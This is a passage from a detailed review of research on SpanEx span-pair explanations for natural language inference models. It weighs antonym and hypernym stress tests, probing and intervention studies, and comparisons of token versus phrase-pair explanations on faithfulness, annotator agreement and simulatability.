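SpanEx cannot show whether a preference for antonyms came from BERT's design, its pre-training or the NLI labels. Its models had already been trained on labelled examples from SNLI or FEVER, where antonyms are a useful sign of contradiction. A learner with quite different initial preferences could learn to use that sign from so many examples. The experiment also doesn't compare these models with ones that weren't pre-trained, although *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* argues that pre-trained networks can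 have entirely different inductive biases from networks trained from scratch.

A further difficulty is that shortcuts and human reasons often involve the same words. *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text* (2025) trained BERT-base-uncased, one of the six models in SpanEx, to classify SNLI examples from the hypothesis alone, and the model reached 72% accuracy. Entailed hypotheses often contained generic words such as "humans" and "activity", while neutral ones often contained modifiers such as "tall" and "sad".

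In SpanEx, a generic word is typically the hypothesis half of a hypothesis-side hypernym, and an added modifier is often part of a premise-side hypernym pair or a dangler. Removing the annotated pair therefore removes both the shortcut and the annotators' reason for the label, so a model that relied on the shortcut could still appear to follow the annotators. Shortcuts cannot explain everything, since the entailment results suggest that the premise matters too, but the possibility that models use them makes a high comprehensiveness score weaker evidence of human-like reasoning.

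The scores support the claim that, when the six models label an SNLI example as a contradiction or as neutral, they depend more on the words that annotators marked as opposites or premise-side hypernyms than on random words. Ray Choudhury and colleagues go further than this, concluding from the same comparison that the models share "the human inductive bias". To test that, researchers could train models on examples in which two cues always occur together, such as an antonym and the word "not", and then test them on examples that separate the cues. If the models followed the antonym, as people presumably would, they would be showing a preference that they had not learned from the training labels.

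## Do controlled tests agree that models use antonyms and hypernyms?

The removal scores show that antonyms and hypernyms matter to a model's prediction, but not that the model recognises how the two words are related. It might only have memorised from its training data that "women" in the premise and "men" in the hypothesis usually go with "contradiction". Removing the two words would then lower its confidence just as much. Controlled tests can separate the two explanations by changing the relation while keeping the rest of the sentence fixed. Most of the tests below date from 2018 to 2024, and several use models from the same families as those in SpanEx.

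### Changing a single word

Glockner, Shwartz and Goldberg (2018), in *Breaking NLI Systems with Sentences that Require Simple Lexical Inferences*, took captions from SNLI's training data and replaced one word in each to create a hypothesis. A synonym or a more general word produces an entailment. An antonym or a co-hyponym (another member of the same category, such as "electric guitar" for "saxophone") produces a contradiction. SpanEx would label co-hyponyms as antonyms.

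All the replacement words occurred in SNLI, and three crowd workers checked each sentence pair. People found the resulting 8,193 pairs easier than SNLI's test set, with an estimated accuracy of 94.1% compared with 87.7%. The pairs were much harder for the three neural networks in the table, which had scored between 84.7% and 87.9% on SNLI. The last column gives the accuracy of a simple rule that looks up the two words in WordNet, a hand-built database of word relations.

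| Words changed | Pairs | Decomposable attention | ESIM | Residual encoder | WordNet rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colours ("red", "blue") | 699 | 85.0% | 96.1% | 87.0% | 98.7% |
| Antonyms ("loves", "dislikes") | 1,147 | 41.6% | 70.4% | 58.2% | 95.5% |
| Countries ("Mexico", "Peru") | 613 | 15.2% | 25.4% | 66.2% | 100.0% |
| Ordinals ("fifth", "16th") | 663 | 2.1% | 21.0% | 5.4% | 40.7% |
| Synonyms ("happy", "joyful") | 894 | 97.5% | 99.7% | 86.1% | 70.5% |
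| All categories | 8,193 | 51.9% | 65.6% | 62.2% | 85.8% |

The high scores for synonyms are probably misleading. A model that answers "entailment" whenever nearly all the words match would get the synonyms right and the contradictions wrong. Glockner and colleagues suggest that the networks were doing something like this.

Accuracy on contradictions depended heavily on how often a word pair had appeared in training contradictions. ESIM was right 40.2% of the time for pairs that had never appeared, 70.6% for pairs that had appeared one to four times, and 98.5% for pairs that had appeared at least 100 times. SpanEx tests models on ordinary SNLI examples, where common opposites such as "women" and "men" probably appeared in training. Its high antonym scores could therefore come from a model that has learned many individual pairs but generalises poorly to new ones.

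In this test, 87% of the pairs are contradictions, so even a model that predicted "contradiction" whenever it detected a changed word would do well. Only 47 pairs are neutral, which is too few to test premise-side hypernyms.

### The antonym stress test

Naik, Ravichander and colleagues built a similar test from MNLI in *Stress Test Evaluation for Natural Language Inference* (2018). A program chose an adjective or noun in a sentence, worked out which of its meanings applied, and replaced it with an antonym from WordNet. For example, "I love the Cinderella story" became "I hate the Cinderella story". This gave 3,295 sentence pairs, all labelled as contradictions. Three people checked a sample of 100 pairs, and at least two of them accepted the label for 86%.

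The six models in the study scored between 3.6% and 36.4%, while random guessing would give 33%. In about 87% of their errors, the models answered "entailment". The study's simple baseline models averaged 67% on the MNLI examples that the dataset's creators had tagged as involving antonyms. Those examples come from ordinary text, which may contain clues to the label other than the antonyms.

Training on an antonym pair helped here too, but did not guarantee success. Of the pairs that both the best and the worst model handled correctly, 89.8% had appeared in a training example labeled as a contradiction, compared with 57.2% of the pairs that both got wrong.

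Pre-trained models did much better. *Stress Test Evaluation of Transformer-based Models in Natural Language Understanding Tasks* (Aspillaga, Carvallo and Araujo, 2020) reports results on the same test for the large versions of BERT, RoBERTa and XLNet. On sentences from the same genres as the training data, BERT scored 64.6%, RoBERTa 63.9% and XLNet 74.7%. The target should be about 86%, because some of the labels are wrong. Even so, BERT and RoBERTa missed many contradictions that people recognised.

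This is compatible with the SpanEx results, which come mostly from contradictions that the models predicted correctly. The stress test also includes antonyms that the model fails to detect. Together, the two results suggest that BERT and RoBERTa rely on the opposition between words when they detect it, but often fail to detect it.

### When the hypothesis gives away the label

A removal score can also be high because one half of the pair is a clue to the label by itself. In SNLI, for example, some words in the hypothesis let a model guess the label without seeing the premise. Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, call such clues annotation artifacts. In one example, the premise describes a woman selling bamboo sticks. The contradictory hypothesis says that she is "not" taking money for them. The neutral one says that she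 is selling them to help provide for her family, and neutral hypotheses often add a purpose like this.

*Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (2026) lists "not", "nobody", "no" and "never" as the main clues to contradiction. Its hypothesis-only model had an average confidence of 0.84 for these clues, 0.62 for clues to neutral and 0.58 for clues to entailment.

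If the hypothesis in the running example were "Nobody is running", an annotator could reasonably mark "two women" and "nobody" as antonyms. The pair could then get a high score even if the model relied on "nobody" alone.

The problem can persist even when accuracy rises or different writers produce the hypotheses. The 2026 study gave less weight to training examples with obvious clues, but leaving out this step lowered accuracy on SNLI by only 0.20 percentage points. SNLI's test set was written in the same way as its training set, so a model loses little accuracy there by using the clues. *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) also found such clues in hypotheses written by language models.

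Aspillaga and colleagues argue that pre-trained models compare the two sentences. When they deleted the premises from MNLI, the accuracy of BERT, RoBERTa and XLNet fell to between 35.2% and 35.5%, about the same as always choosing the most common label. But the models had never been trained on examples without a premise, and may have given a default answer. The result doesn't rule out that a word such as "nobody" influences them when the premise is present.

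The one-word tests avoid most of this problem, because their hypotheses are ordinary sentences with a single substitution. Other controlled tests can introduce new clues. *Teaching Syntax by Adversarial Distraction* turned "A woman is using a large umbrella" into "A woman is being used by a large umbrella" to test whether models use word order. After training on such examples, a model given only the hypothesis classified 95.98% of the reversed sentences correctly, compared with 67.89% of ordinary SNLI examples, presumably because many reversed sentences are absurd regardless of the premise.

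### Hypernyms with and without "not"

In *Neural Natural Language Inference Models Partially Embed Theories of Lexical Entailment*, Geiger, Richardson and Potts (2020) tested hypernyms by replacing a noun in an SNLI sentence with a more general or more specific one. They paired the two sentences in both orders, with each sentence as the premise in turn. "The children are holding flowers" entails "The children are holding plants", but the reverse order is neutral. Adding "not" to both sentences swaps the two labels. Their dataset, MoNLI, has 1,476 examples without "not" and 1,202 with it, divided equally between entailment and neutral.

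| Model trained on SNLI | SNLI | MoNLI without "not" | MoNLI with "not" |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 90.8% | 94.4% | 2.2% |
| ESIM | 87.9% | 86.6% | 39.4% |

The MoNLI result without "not" supports the SpanEx finding on hypernyms. Removing both words shows that the pair matters, and MoNLI also shows that BERT's answer depends on which sentence has the more general word.

The result with "not" shows how limited this ability is. BERT scored 2.2%, far below chance, because it gave nearly the same answers as if "not" had been absent. The SpanEx rules for hypernyms fail on the same kind of sentence, so BERT's hypernym pairs could look like a good explanation of its prediction even when that prediction is wrong.

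Models have little opportunity to learn the correct rule from SNLI, since only 38 of its examples have a negation in both sentences. Adding MNLI, which has about 18,000 such examples, made almost no difference. After training on some of the negated MoNLI examples, BERT's accuracy rose to 90.0% on negated examples with nouns not in that training set, and its accuracy on SNLI barely changed. ESIM reached 96.2% on the new nouns, but its accuracy on SNLI fell to 56.9%.

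In MoNLI examples without "not", the hypothesis with the more general word is always the entailed one. Entailed hypotheses in SNLI also tend to contain generic words, so a model could learn to answer "entailment" when it sees words such as "person" or "food" in the hypothesis, without comparing them with the premise. Such a model would do well on examples without "not" and badly on examples with it, as BERT did. One way to test for this would be to use the same word as the more general one in some examples and the more specific one in others. For instance, "dogs" is more general than "pugs" but more specific than "animals", so a model that looked only at the hypothesis could not get both right.

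### Swapping vectors inside BERT

Geiger and colleagues also looked for the relation inside the version of BERT they had trained on negated examples. They started with an algorithm that solves MoNLI perfectly. It finds the relation between the two nouns and reverses it if the sentences contain "not". If BERT works this way, one of its internal vectors should store the relation before the model takes "not" into account.

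They tested this with interchange interventions, which move a vector from one example to another:

1. Run BERT on a negated example with "trees" in the premise and "elms" in the hypothesis. The correct answer is entailment.
2. Run it on a second example, with "pugs" in the premise and "dogs" in the hypothesis, and save the vector at one position in one layer.
3. Run the first example again, but replace its vector at that position with the saved one.
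4. Compare the new answer with the algorithm's. The second example has the opposite relation between its nouns, so the answer should change from entailment to neutral.

If both examples have the same relation, the swap should not change the answer. This method has an advantage over removing words because the text stays intact and the algorithm gives an exact prediction for every swap.

The researchers considered 36 places where BERT might store the relation: the CLS token and the two nouns, in each of the 12 layers. After preliminary tests, they chose the hypothesis noun in the third layer. They then tried every pair of examples in MoNLI, about seven million swaps, and searched for groups of examples in which all the swaps agreed with the algorithm. The four largest groups they reported had 98, 63, 47 and 37 examples. If the swaps had random effects, the expected number of groups with more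 than 20 examples would be below 10⁻⁸.

The agreement is therefore not a coincidence, but the largest group covers less than 4% of MoNLI. Geiger and colleagues conclude that BERT "partially embeds" the algorithm. They say larger groups may exist, because they searched only one location thoroughly and used a quick search method.

Swapping vectors at the hypothesis noun also doesn't rule out the earlier shortcut. The vector there might encode that "dogs" is a general word rather than that it is more general than "pugs", and swapping it could change the answer in the same way. This model had also received special training on hypernyms under negation, so the experiment is better evidence of what BERT can learn than of how the SpanEx models work.

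### Changing the relation or the context

Julia Rozanova and colleagues tested word relations and context separately, using the NLI-XY dataset. Each example places two nouns or noun phrases in the same sentence frame, such as "I did not eat any … for breakfast". The correct label depends on the relation between them and on whether the frame preserves that relation (upward monotone) or reverses it (downward monotone).

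Rozanova, Valentino and Freitas (2024), in *Estimating the Causal Effects of Natural Logic Features in Transformer-Based NLI Models*, changed one of these at a time and counted how often the prediction changed. Two of their measures concern the nouns:

sensitivity = changed predictions / replacements that should change the label,

unwanted effect = changed predictions / replacements that should not change the label.

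A perfect model would score 1 on the first and 0 on the second. To calculate the unwanted effect, the researchers replaced the nouns with others that have the same relation to each other. For example, they might replace "students" and "first-year students" with "people" and "women".

| Model and training data | Sensitivity | Unwanted effect |
|---|---|---|
| BERT-base, SNLI | 0.350 | 0.341 |
| RoBERTa-large, MNLI | 0.613 | 0.343 |
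| RoBERTa-large, SNLI, MNLI, FEVER and ANLI | 0.682 | 0.294 |
| RoBERTa-large, MNLI and HELP | 0.754 | 0.276 |

HELP is a training set designed to teach models about monotonicity. All three RoBERTa models changed their predictions much more often when the relation changed than when it stayed the same, so the relation influences their predictions. Other things influence them substantially too, since even in the best of these models, more than a quarter of predictions changed when the new nouns had the same relation as the old ones. The sensitivity score can also overstate how well a model uses the relation, because it counts any change in the prediction, including a change to the wrong label.

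The BERT result is poor evidence about BERT in general, although it appears to contradict the 94.4% that Geiger and colleagues reported. This copy of BERT was unusually weak, scoring only 76.6% on SNLI even with neutral and contradiction combined into one label, which is easier than the usual task with three labels. An earlier version of the study, *Estimating the Causal Effects of Natural Logic Features in Neural NLI Models* (2023), warns that published models order their output labels differently and that the researchers may have misread some of them, which could explain the low score.

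Models trained only on the standard datasets often kept their answer when a new sentence frame reversed the correct label, and RoBERTa-large trained on MNLI was among the least sensitive to the frame. The 2023 version suggests that such models answer "entailment" whenever the hypothesis has the more general noun, regardless of context. This fits BERT's failure on "not". Training on HELP greatly improved the models' sensitivity to context.

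### Reading and erasing the relation

*Decomposing Natural Logic Inferences for Neural NLI* (Rozanova, Ferreira and colleagues, 2021) looked for the same information in the models' vectors by training simple linear classifiers, known as probes, on the vectors for the two nouns. For RoBERTa-large trained on MNLI, a probe identified the relation with 84% accuracy but the direction of the context with only 59%, where always choosing the more common direction would give about 51%. After the model was trained on HELP, probe accuracy was 76% for the relation and 84% for the direction, and the model's accuracy on NLI-XY rose from 59% to 81%.

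A probe can show that information is present, but not that the model uses it. In *Interventional Probing in High Dimensions*, Rozanova, Valentino and colleagues (2023) tested whether models use the relation by erasing it from the final CLS vector, which the classifier uses to choose the label. They repeatedly trained a probe and removed the directions it relied on, until no linear probe could recover the relation. This changed the accuracy of the RoBERTa model trained on HELP by only 0.06 percentage points.

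This result does not establish that the model makes no use of the relation, because erasing the correct label in the same way lowered accuracy by only 1.57 points. A classifier must depend on information about the label, so the method evidently removed too little to have an effect. The opposite experiment was more informative. Keeping only the directions that the relation probes had found restored accuracy quickly, and more steadily than keeping random directions. This is only modest evidence that the model uses the relation, because a few random directions were sometimes enough to restore full accuracy.

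### Giving word relations to language models

*Semantic Abstraction for Natural Language Inference* (Torres-Moreno and Hermosillo-Valadez, 2026) tested whether six large language models from the Gemma 2, Llama 3 and Phi-3 families answer better when the prompt includes the relations between words. Without the relations, the models scored between 61.5% and 87.4% on balanced samples from SNLI.

The researchers took relations from ConceptNet, a database of everyday knowledge, and sorted them into four groups that closely resemble SpanEx's categories. The first group contains equivalent words and cases where the hypothesis is more general. The second contains opposites and other mutually exclusive words, the third cases where the hypothesis is more specific, and the fourth words in the hypothesis with no match in the premise. Each model answered every question four times, once with each group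 in the prompt. A decision tree trained on labelled examples then chose the final label from the four answers.

| Model | SNLI accuracy alone | With relations and decision tree |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 63.1% | 74.7% |
| Llama 3.2 | 61.5% | 69.8% |
| Gemma 2 | 73.6% | 78.9% |
| Gemma 2, 2B | 65.3% | 67.3% |
| Phi-3 | 76.3% | 83.2% |
| Phi-3 medium | 87.4% | 87.8% |

Torres-Moreno and Hermosillo-Valadez interpret the gains as evidence that the relations fill gaps in the models' knowledge, but their other results suggest that the gains come at least partly from the decision tree. On SNLI, adding a single group to the prompt generally lowered accuracy. On SICK, another NLI dataset, taking a majority vote of the four answers was about as accurate as the model alone, or less accurate. The tree also learned from labelled examples that the unaided models did not receive, so it could correct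 a model's habits, such as answering "neutral" too often, without any knowledge of word meanings.

The word relations were sometimes wrong. In one example from the paper, the database links classify a long-sleeved white shirt as a kind of T-shirt. The study also doesn't report accuracy separately for antonyms and hypernyms, and it used small models from 2024, so it can't show how well the strongest current models handle either relation. Training the same decision tree on four answers to prompts without word relations would show how much of the improvement came from the relations.

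## Are phrase pairs better explanations than highlighted words?

A span pair shows which parts of two sentences belong together, but it isn't necessarily a better explanation than a list of important words. Sun and colleagues compared token, token-pair and span-pair explanations directly in *A Unified Framework for Input Feature Attribution Analysis* (2024; final version published in 2025). Span pairs were best at preserving a model's prediction and at helping a second model imitate the first, but they were never best at finding the words whose removal changes the prediction.

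The researchers tested BERT-base and BART-base on SNLI and FEVER. BART adds a decoder, which generates text, to an encoder like BERT's. The models' F1 scores ranged from 84.88% to 89.49%. The researchers produced token explanations with Shapley values, attention or integrated gradients, and token-pair explanations with the pairwise counterparts of these techniques. They then grouped the token pairs into span pairs with the Louvain method. This gave twelve combinations of model, dataset and technique.

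The table shows in how many cases each kind of explanation had the best score:

| Test | Token | Token-pair | Span-pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehensiveness | 7 | 5 | 0 |
| Sufficiency | 3 | 2 | 7 |
| Agreement with annotators on single words | 0 | 4 | 8 |
| Simulatability | 2 | 0 | 10 |
| Complexity (one tie) | 4 | 1 | 6 |

### Equal numbers of tokens

The top item in a token explanation is one token, while the top item in a span-pair explanation may contain eight, so removing the top item of each would favour span pairs. Sun and colleagues therefore count the distinct tokens in the top *k* span pairs, then take enough of the top tokens or token pairs to reach the same number. They set *k* to 3 for the faithfulness tests and 1 for simulatability.

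Suppose the top span pair in the running example is "two women" and "two men", which has four tokens. The token explanation is then the four highest-scoring tokens, perhaps "women", "men", "running" and "walking". The token-pair explanation might be "women" with "men" and "running" with "walking". The token counts can't always match exactly. For example, if the budget is three tokens and the top two token pairs share no token, the token-pair explanation can have either two tokens or four.

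Equal budgets make the comparison fairer but put span pairs at a disadvantage in the comprehensiveness test. In this example, "two" takes up half the budget and contributes nothing to the contradiction. Deleting the four separate tokens removes both contrasts, while deleting the span pair leaves the contrast between "are running" and "are walking". A method that must choose unbroken phrases will often waste part of its budget on such words.

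### Faithfulness

SpanEx measured faithfulness by the drop in the predicted label's probability. Sun and colleagues instead count how often the label changes, so a drop from 0.95 to 0.55 doesn't affect the score. They replace words with mask tokens and average the results over increasing numbers of masked words.

The comprehensiveness score counts how many labels change when the explanation is masked, so a higher score is better. It is less clear whether a higher sufficiency score is better. The printed equation gives a score of 1 when the selected words preserve the label, which would make a higher score better. But the text, an appendix and the figure captions all describe the opposite measure, in which a changed label scores 1 and a lower score is better. If the equation were right, span pairs would be the worst kind of explanation in 7 of the 12 cases instead of the best.

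The equation is probably the mistake. Token explanations beat random words on comprehensiveness in every case, and the researchers report the same for sufficiency. Reversing the sufficiency score would mean that these tokens always preserved the prediction less well than random ones, which is implausible. The equation is unchanged in the version Sun reprinted in a 2026 doctoral thesis.

Span pairs also beat their random baseline on comprehensiveness in every case, unlike in the SpanEx study. Sun and colleagues used as many random tokens as there were in the extracted pairs, but SpanEx did not. Differences in length may therefore explain part of the poor SpanEx result, although the two studies also measured the effect of removing words differently.

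On FEVER, token pairs and span pairs often did no better than random choices in the sufficiency test. The researchers suggest that longer inputs make the models harder to explain. Span pairs still led overall on sufficiency, which the researchers attribute to coherent phrases giving the model more usable text than scattered words.

For BERT, attention gave the most comprehensive token explanations. These score each token by the last-layer attention between it and the CLS position. Part of this attention feeds into the classifier, unlike the attention between the two sentences, which the pair explanations use. Some of the advantage of single tokens may therefore come from a better source of scores rather than from the format of the explanation.

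Span pairs can do well on sufficiency and badly on comprehensiveness, since a pair can be enough for a label without being the only reason for it. *Sufficient and Necessary Explanations (and What Lies in Between)* argues that neither property alone may fully show which features matter to a model. Sun notes that some applications don't need comprehensive explanations, because people tend to prefer simple ones with few causes.

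### Agreement with annotators, compared with chance

The second test compares explanations with human annotations, using average precision. Starting from the top of a ranked list, it calculates precision (the share of selected items that annotators also marked) and recall (the share of the annotators' items found so far). The score is

AP = Σ (*R*ᵢ − *R*ᵢ₋₁) × *P*ᵢ,

where *P*ᵢ and *R*ᵢ are precision and recall after *i* items. For example, if annotators marked two pairs and a method ranks them first and third, its score is ½ × 1 + ½ × ⅔ = 0.83.

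At the interaction level, a method has to find the right pairs. The results, in per cent, are:

| Model, dataset and explanation | Shapley | Attention | Gradients | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, SNLI, span pairs | 30.18 | 57.40 | 39.40 | 33.82 |
| BERT, SNLI, token pairs | 29.02 | 37.02 | 35.06 | 23.42 |
| BERT, FEVER, span pairs | 19.92 | 28.12 | 27.45 | 19.33 |
| BERT, FEVER, token pairs | 3.96 | 10.27 | 21.30 | 10.23 |
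| BART, SNLI, span pairs | 37.36 | 47.33 | 34.18 | 28.25 |
| BART, SNLI, token pairs | 32.36 | 35.17 | 33.06 | 13.80 |
| BART, FEVER, span pairs | 22.86 | 20.66 | 18.72 | 16.76 |
| BART, FEVER, token pairs | 4.71 | 2.64 | 10.54 | 8.64 |

Span pairs score higher than token pairs in all 12 cases, and Sun and colleagues conclude that people would find span pairs more plausible. However, random span pairs also score higher than random token pairs. Span pairs beat their random baseline by more than token pairs beat theirs in only 6 of the 12 cases.

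The base technique matters at least as much as the explanation's format. For BERT on SNLI, attention-based span pairs beat the random score by nearly 24 points, while Shapley-based ones fall below it. Attention may do better here because it tends to link identical or similar words, which annotators and the SpanEx program marked as synonyms.

The token-level test measures only whether the explanation contains the right words, not how it pairs them. The best span-pair score for BERT on SNLI is 78.26%, but random span pairs reach 76.96%. Random pairs probably score this high because the annotations cover most of the text. In the running example, the high-level antonyms include all eight words, so any selection would be correct.

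At the token level, span pairs beat their random baseline in 7 of the 12 cases, token pairs in 8 and token explanations in 2. The clearest success is BART on SNLI, where gradient-based span pairs score 82.76% and random ones 70.04%. Small differences mean little, because even the random score for span pairs on SNLI varies between models, from 76.96% with BERT to 70.04% with BART.

The researchers also scored the three kinds of explanation against different reference annotations. For SNLI, they compared token explanations with the words highlighted in e-SNLI, and pair explanations with the words in SpanEx. Span pairs may therefore score higher because their reference set was easier to match. Even the best span-pair method was much better at finding marked words than at pairing them, and Sun and colleagues acknowledge that it remains difficult to form pairs that people find plausible.

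### Predicting the model's answers

Simulatability measures whether an explanation makes a model's answers easier to predict. Sun and colleagues train other models of the same type, called agents, to reproduce the original model's labels, including the wrong ones. One agent receives only the premise and hypothesis. The others also receive explanations, in both training and testing. The score is the increase in F1 over the agent without explanations.

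They tried two formats. In the first, angle brackets enclose each selected word or span, and a number gives its rank. The two halves of a pair have the same number. In the second, a list of the selected words or pairs follows the sentences. The table gives the average gain in F1 points over the 12 cases:

| Format | Token | Token-pair | Span-pair | Cases in which span pairs were best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
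| Brackets | 3.1 | 3.0 | 4.8 | 10 |
| List | 2.9 | 2.2 | 4.2 | 8 |

The study reports that span pairs were best in 9 of the 12 cases with brackets, but its tables show 10. The discrepancy may come from BART on FEVER with Shapley values, where the token explanations' gain of 6.7 is in bold as the best, although span pairs gained 7.2.

Span pairs with brackets helped most for BART on SNLI with Shapley values, where they raised the agent's F1 by 7.9 points, from 79.9% to 87.8%. Token explanations raised it slightly more, to 88.2%. Some other differences are also only a few tenths of a point, and the tables don't show how much the scores vary between training runs.

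Token pairs helped no more than single tokens, so pairing alone does not seem to explain why span pairs helped. Span pairs may have helped because they keep phrases intact, or because they make the input tidier, since a pair of two-word spans needs only two sets of brackets and four separate tokens need four. Testing unpaired spans would help to separate these possibilities.

An agent can also exploit patterns useless to a person. Suppose a method highlighted the first word of every entailment and the last word of every contradiction. An agent could learn this code and predict the label perfectly. The choice of words can contain information about the label if the method uses the model's prediction to choose them. This counts against Sun's argument that highlights add no new information to the text and so cannot leak the answer in the way a written explanation can.

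### Complexity

The fourth test treats an explanation as simpler when a few items have most of the total score. Sun and colleagues divide each item's absolute score by the total, which gives a share *P*ᵢ, and calculate the entropy

−Σ *P*ᵢ ln *P*ᵢ.

The entropy of four items is 0.94 if their shares are 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, and reaches its maximum of 1.39 if their shares are equal. To keep the comparison fair, the researchers set the number of items for all three kinds of explanation to the number of span pairs found in the example.

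Averaged over the 12 cases, the entropy is 2.23 for span pairs, 2.33 for single tokens and 2.63 for token pairs. The researchers conclude that span pairs and single tokens may be easier to understand than token pairs. For BERT on SNLI, scoring every item equally would give an entropy of 2.62, which corresponds to about 14 items per example.

Using only the top 14 scores probably makes token pairs look worse. An average-length SNLI example has 22 tokens but 112 token pairs, and the top 14 of 112 scores are likely to be closer together than the top 14 of 22. Entropy also doesn't depend on which words receive the scores. An explanation that gave its entire score to the pair "while" and "watches" would have the lowest possible entropy, even though the SpanEx researchers judged that pair incorrect.

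### Using the explanations to generate text

A later system, G-TEx, tests whether the three kinds of explanation can improve explanations written in full sentences. Such sentences are easy to read, but they may describe reasons that played no part in the prediction. Yuan, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Graph-Guided Textual Explanation Generation Framework*, try to prevent this in four steps:

1. Train a model, either T5-large or BART-large, to predict the label.
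2. Use its attention weights to extract important tokens, token pairs or span pairs.
3. Turn the result into a graph in which each token is a node.
4. Add a graph layer three quarters of the way up the encoder, and train the model to output both a label and a written explanation.

For token explanations, the graph links the top 30% of tokens to one another. For token pairs, it links the two tokens in each of the top 30% of pairs. For span pairs, it links all the tokens within a span and every token in one span to every token in the other. In the main version, the graph layer updates the vector of each token *v* as

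*h*′ᵥ = σ(*W*[*h*ᵥ, mean of *h*ᵤ]),

where *u* runs over the tokens linked to *v*, *W* contains learned weights and σ is an activation function. A link between "women" and "men" therefore gives each word's vector direct access to the other's.

To test faithfulness, Yuan and colleagues insert random adjectives before nouns, making 16 altered versions of each example. If an inserted word changes the predicted label, the new explanation should mention it. For example, if changing "two women" to "two tired women" changes the label, an explanation that doesn't mention "tired" counts as unfaithful.

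The table shows the percentage of all examples with at least one unfaithful explanation, averaged over five training runs. In the ComVE dataset, a model has to choose which of two statements violates common sense.

| Explanation in the graph | e-SNLI, T5 | e-SNLI, BART | ComVE, T5 | ComVE, BART |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17.68 | 22.52 | 68.96 | 70.50 |
| Tokens | 11.07 | 14.75 | 57.48 | 58.32 |
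| Token pairs | 11.00 | 15.68 | 76.94 | 68.08 |
| Span pairs | 10.08 | 14.64 | 76.39 | 63.76 |

On e-SNLI, all three kinds clearly improved on the model without a graph. Span pairs had the best averages, but they led single tokens by at most one percentage point, and the standard deviations across runs were 1.1 to 2.1 points. The results therefore don't establish that pairs are better than single words for NLI.

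Part of the improvement comes from more stable predictions. Judging by the figures for T5 on e-SNLI, an inserted adjective changed the label in about 37% of examples without a graph and about 30% with span pairs. An unfaithful explanation has fewer opportunities to occur when the label changes less often. The explanations themselves also improved. Among examples whose label changed, the share with an unfaithful explanation fell from 47.70% without a graph to 33.25% with span pairs and 33.83% with single tokens.

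The comparison doesn't isolate the value of pairing, because the graph for single tokens also contains pairs. If the top tokens are "women", "men", "running" and "walking", the graph links "women" to both "men" and "walking". The model can learn which of these links to use.

### Why single words did better on ComVE

In each ComVE example, Yuan and colleagues used the same question, asking which statement is against common sense, as the first part and both statements as the second. Every pair therefore linked a word in the question to a word in one of the statements. These links do little to explain why one statement makes less sense than the other.

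The division also prevented pairs from linking the two statements, although the task is to compare them. A graph of single tokens could link important words in both. Making each statement a separate part would test pairs more fairly. For T5, explanations were less faithful with pairs than without a graph, even though the researchers describe all their differences from that baseline as significant improvements.

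### Human ratings of the written explanations

Three doctoral students in computer science rated 100 explanations from each version of T5 on a scale from 1 to 7. These ratings used a different graph layer from the main faithfulness results. On e-SNLI, they were:

| Explanation in the graph | Coverage | Lack of redundancy | Lack of contradiction | Overall quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.72 | 5.86 | 6.67 | 6.28 |
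| Tokens | 6.74 | 5.80 | 6.67 | 6.06 |
| Token pairs | 6.75 | 5.95 | 6.64 | 6.37 |
| Span pairs | 6.67 | 5.92 | 6.72 | 6.26 |

Explanations guided by span pairs scored slightly lower on overall quality than those from the model without a graph, and pairwise agreement between raters on these scores averaged only 0.29. The graphs probably did little harm to the writing, but the ratings don't show that people preferred one kind of guidance.

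### The tension between comprehensiveness and human agreement

Sun and colleagues report a trade-off between comprehensiveness and agreement with annotators. Span pairs tend to agree best with annotators but are the least comprehensive, and the reverse is true of single tokens. Shapley-based explanations also did well on comprehensiveness but poorly at finding the annotators' pairs. The researchers suggest that the most faithful explanations, and the model's actual reasoning, may look less plausible to users.

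A less pessimistic reading is that the phrase format itself raises agreement with annotators and lowers the score on the removal test, which could happen even if people and the model relied on the same words. Annotators marked phrases, so a method that outputs phrases has an advantage in matching them. But the phrases also contain words such as "two" that matter little to the prediction, and these take up part of the fixed number of words that the test removes.

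The SpanEx results for antonyms show that phrases people marked can affect a model's predictions more than random phrases, which also suggests that the conflict is not inevitable. The weakness may instead be in how the Louvain method finds and ranks span pairs. Sun and colleagues propose combining span pairs with token explanations.

In the 2026 thesis, Sun still treats the tension as unresolved and reports a similar one in CLUE, a system that explains a fact-checking model's uncertainty. The version of CLUE that stayed closer to the extracted span pairs was more faithful, but people found the looser version more helpful.

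### What users might gain

None of these studies asked people to use span pairs. Sun and colleagues rely on earlier research in which an agent's results correlated with people's judgements of how useful an explanation was. That correlation supports using simulatability as a first test, but an agent can learn from thousands of examples, while a person may see only a few explanations.

The user study in the thesis tested written explanations for fact-checking. Participants saw a claim, the model's verdict and its certainty, and could open two evidence passages. Some also received an explanation of the verdict or of the model's uncertainty. Sun reports that 64% of participants opened both passages for every claim, and that the two kinds of explanation did not differ significantly in usefulness. Span pairs might help such users find the relevant part of the evidence, but the study did not test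 this.

A direct test could show people the same words as separate highlights, as intact but unlinked phrases, and as linked phrase pairs. Participants would then predict the model's answer, including when that answer was wrong. If they did better with linked pairs than with unlinked phrases, the benefit would come from the pairing and not just from more readable text.

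## Can relation types be assigned automatically, and does this work on newer models?

The SpanEx extraction method finds pairs such as "one tan girl" and "a boy", but a person has to work out that they are antonyms. Ray Choudhury and colleagues also tested it only on models from the BERT family. Later work partly fills both gaps, since a language model can label most extracted pairs correctly and the extraction also runs on newer models that generate text. However, a correct label only describes how the two phrases relate and doesn't show that the model being explained relied on that relation.

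Other researchers build classifiers that must first label phrases, or list facts about them, and then use those labels or facts to judge the sentence pair. These classifiers are between 0.5 and 14 percentage points less accurate than ordinary text models.

### How CLUE labels phrase pairs

CLUE is a system that explains why a fact-checking model is unsure of its verdict. Sun, Warren and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining Sources of Uncertainty in Automated Fact-Checking*, designed it for a claim with two pieces of evidence, which may agree or conflict. The model decides whether the evidence supports the claim, refutes it or is neutral, so the task resembles NLI with two premises. CLUE works in four steps:

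1. Measure the model's uncertainty as the entropy of its three label probabilities, which is highest when all three labels are equally likely.
2. Extract span pairs between the claim and each piece of evidence, and between the two pieces of evidence. As in SpanEx, the pairs come from one attention head in the last layer and the Louvain algorithm.
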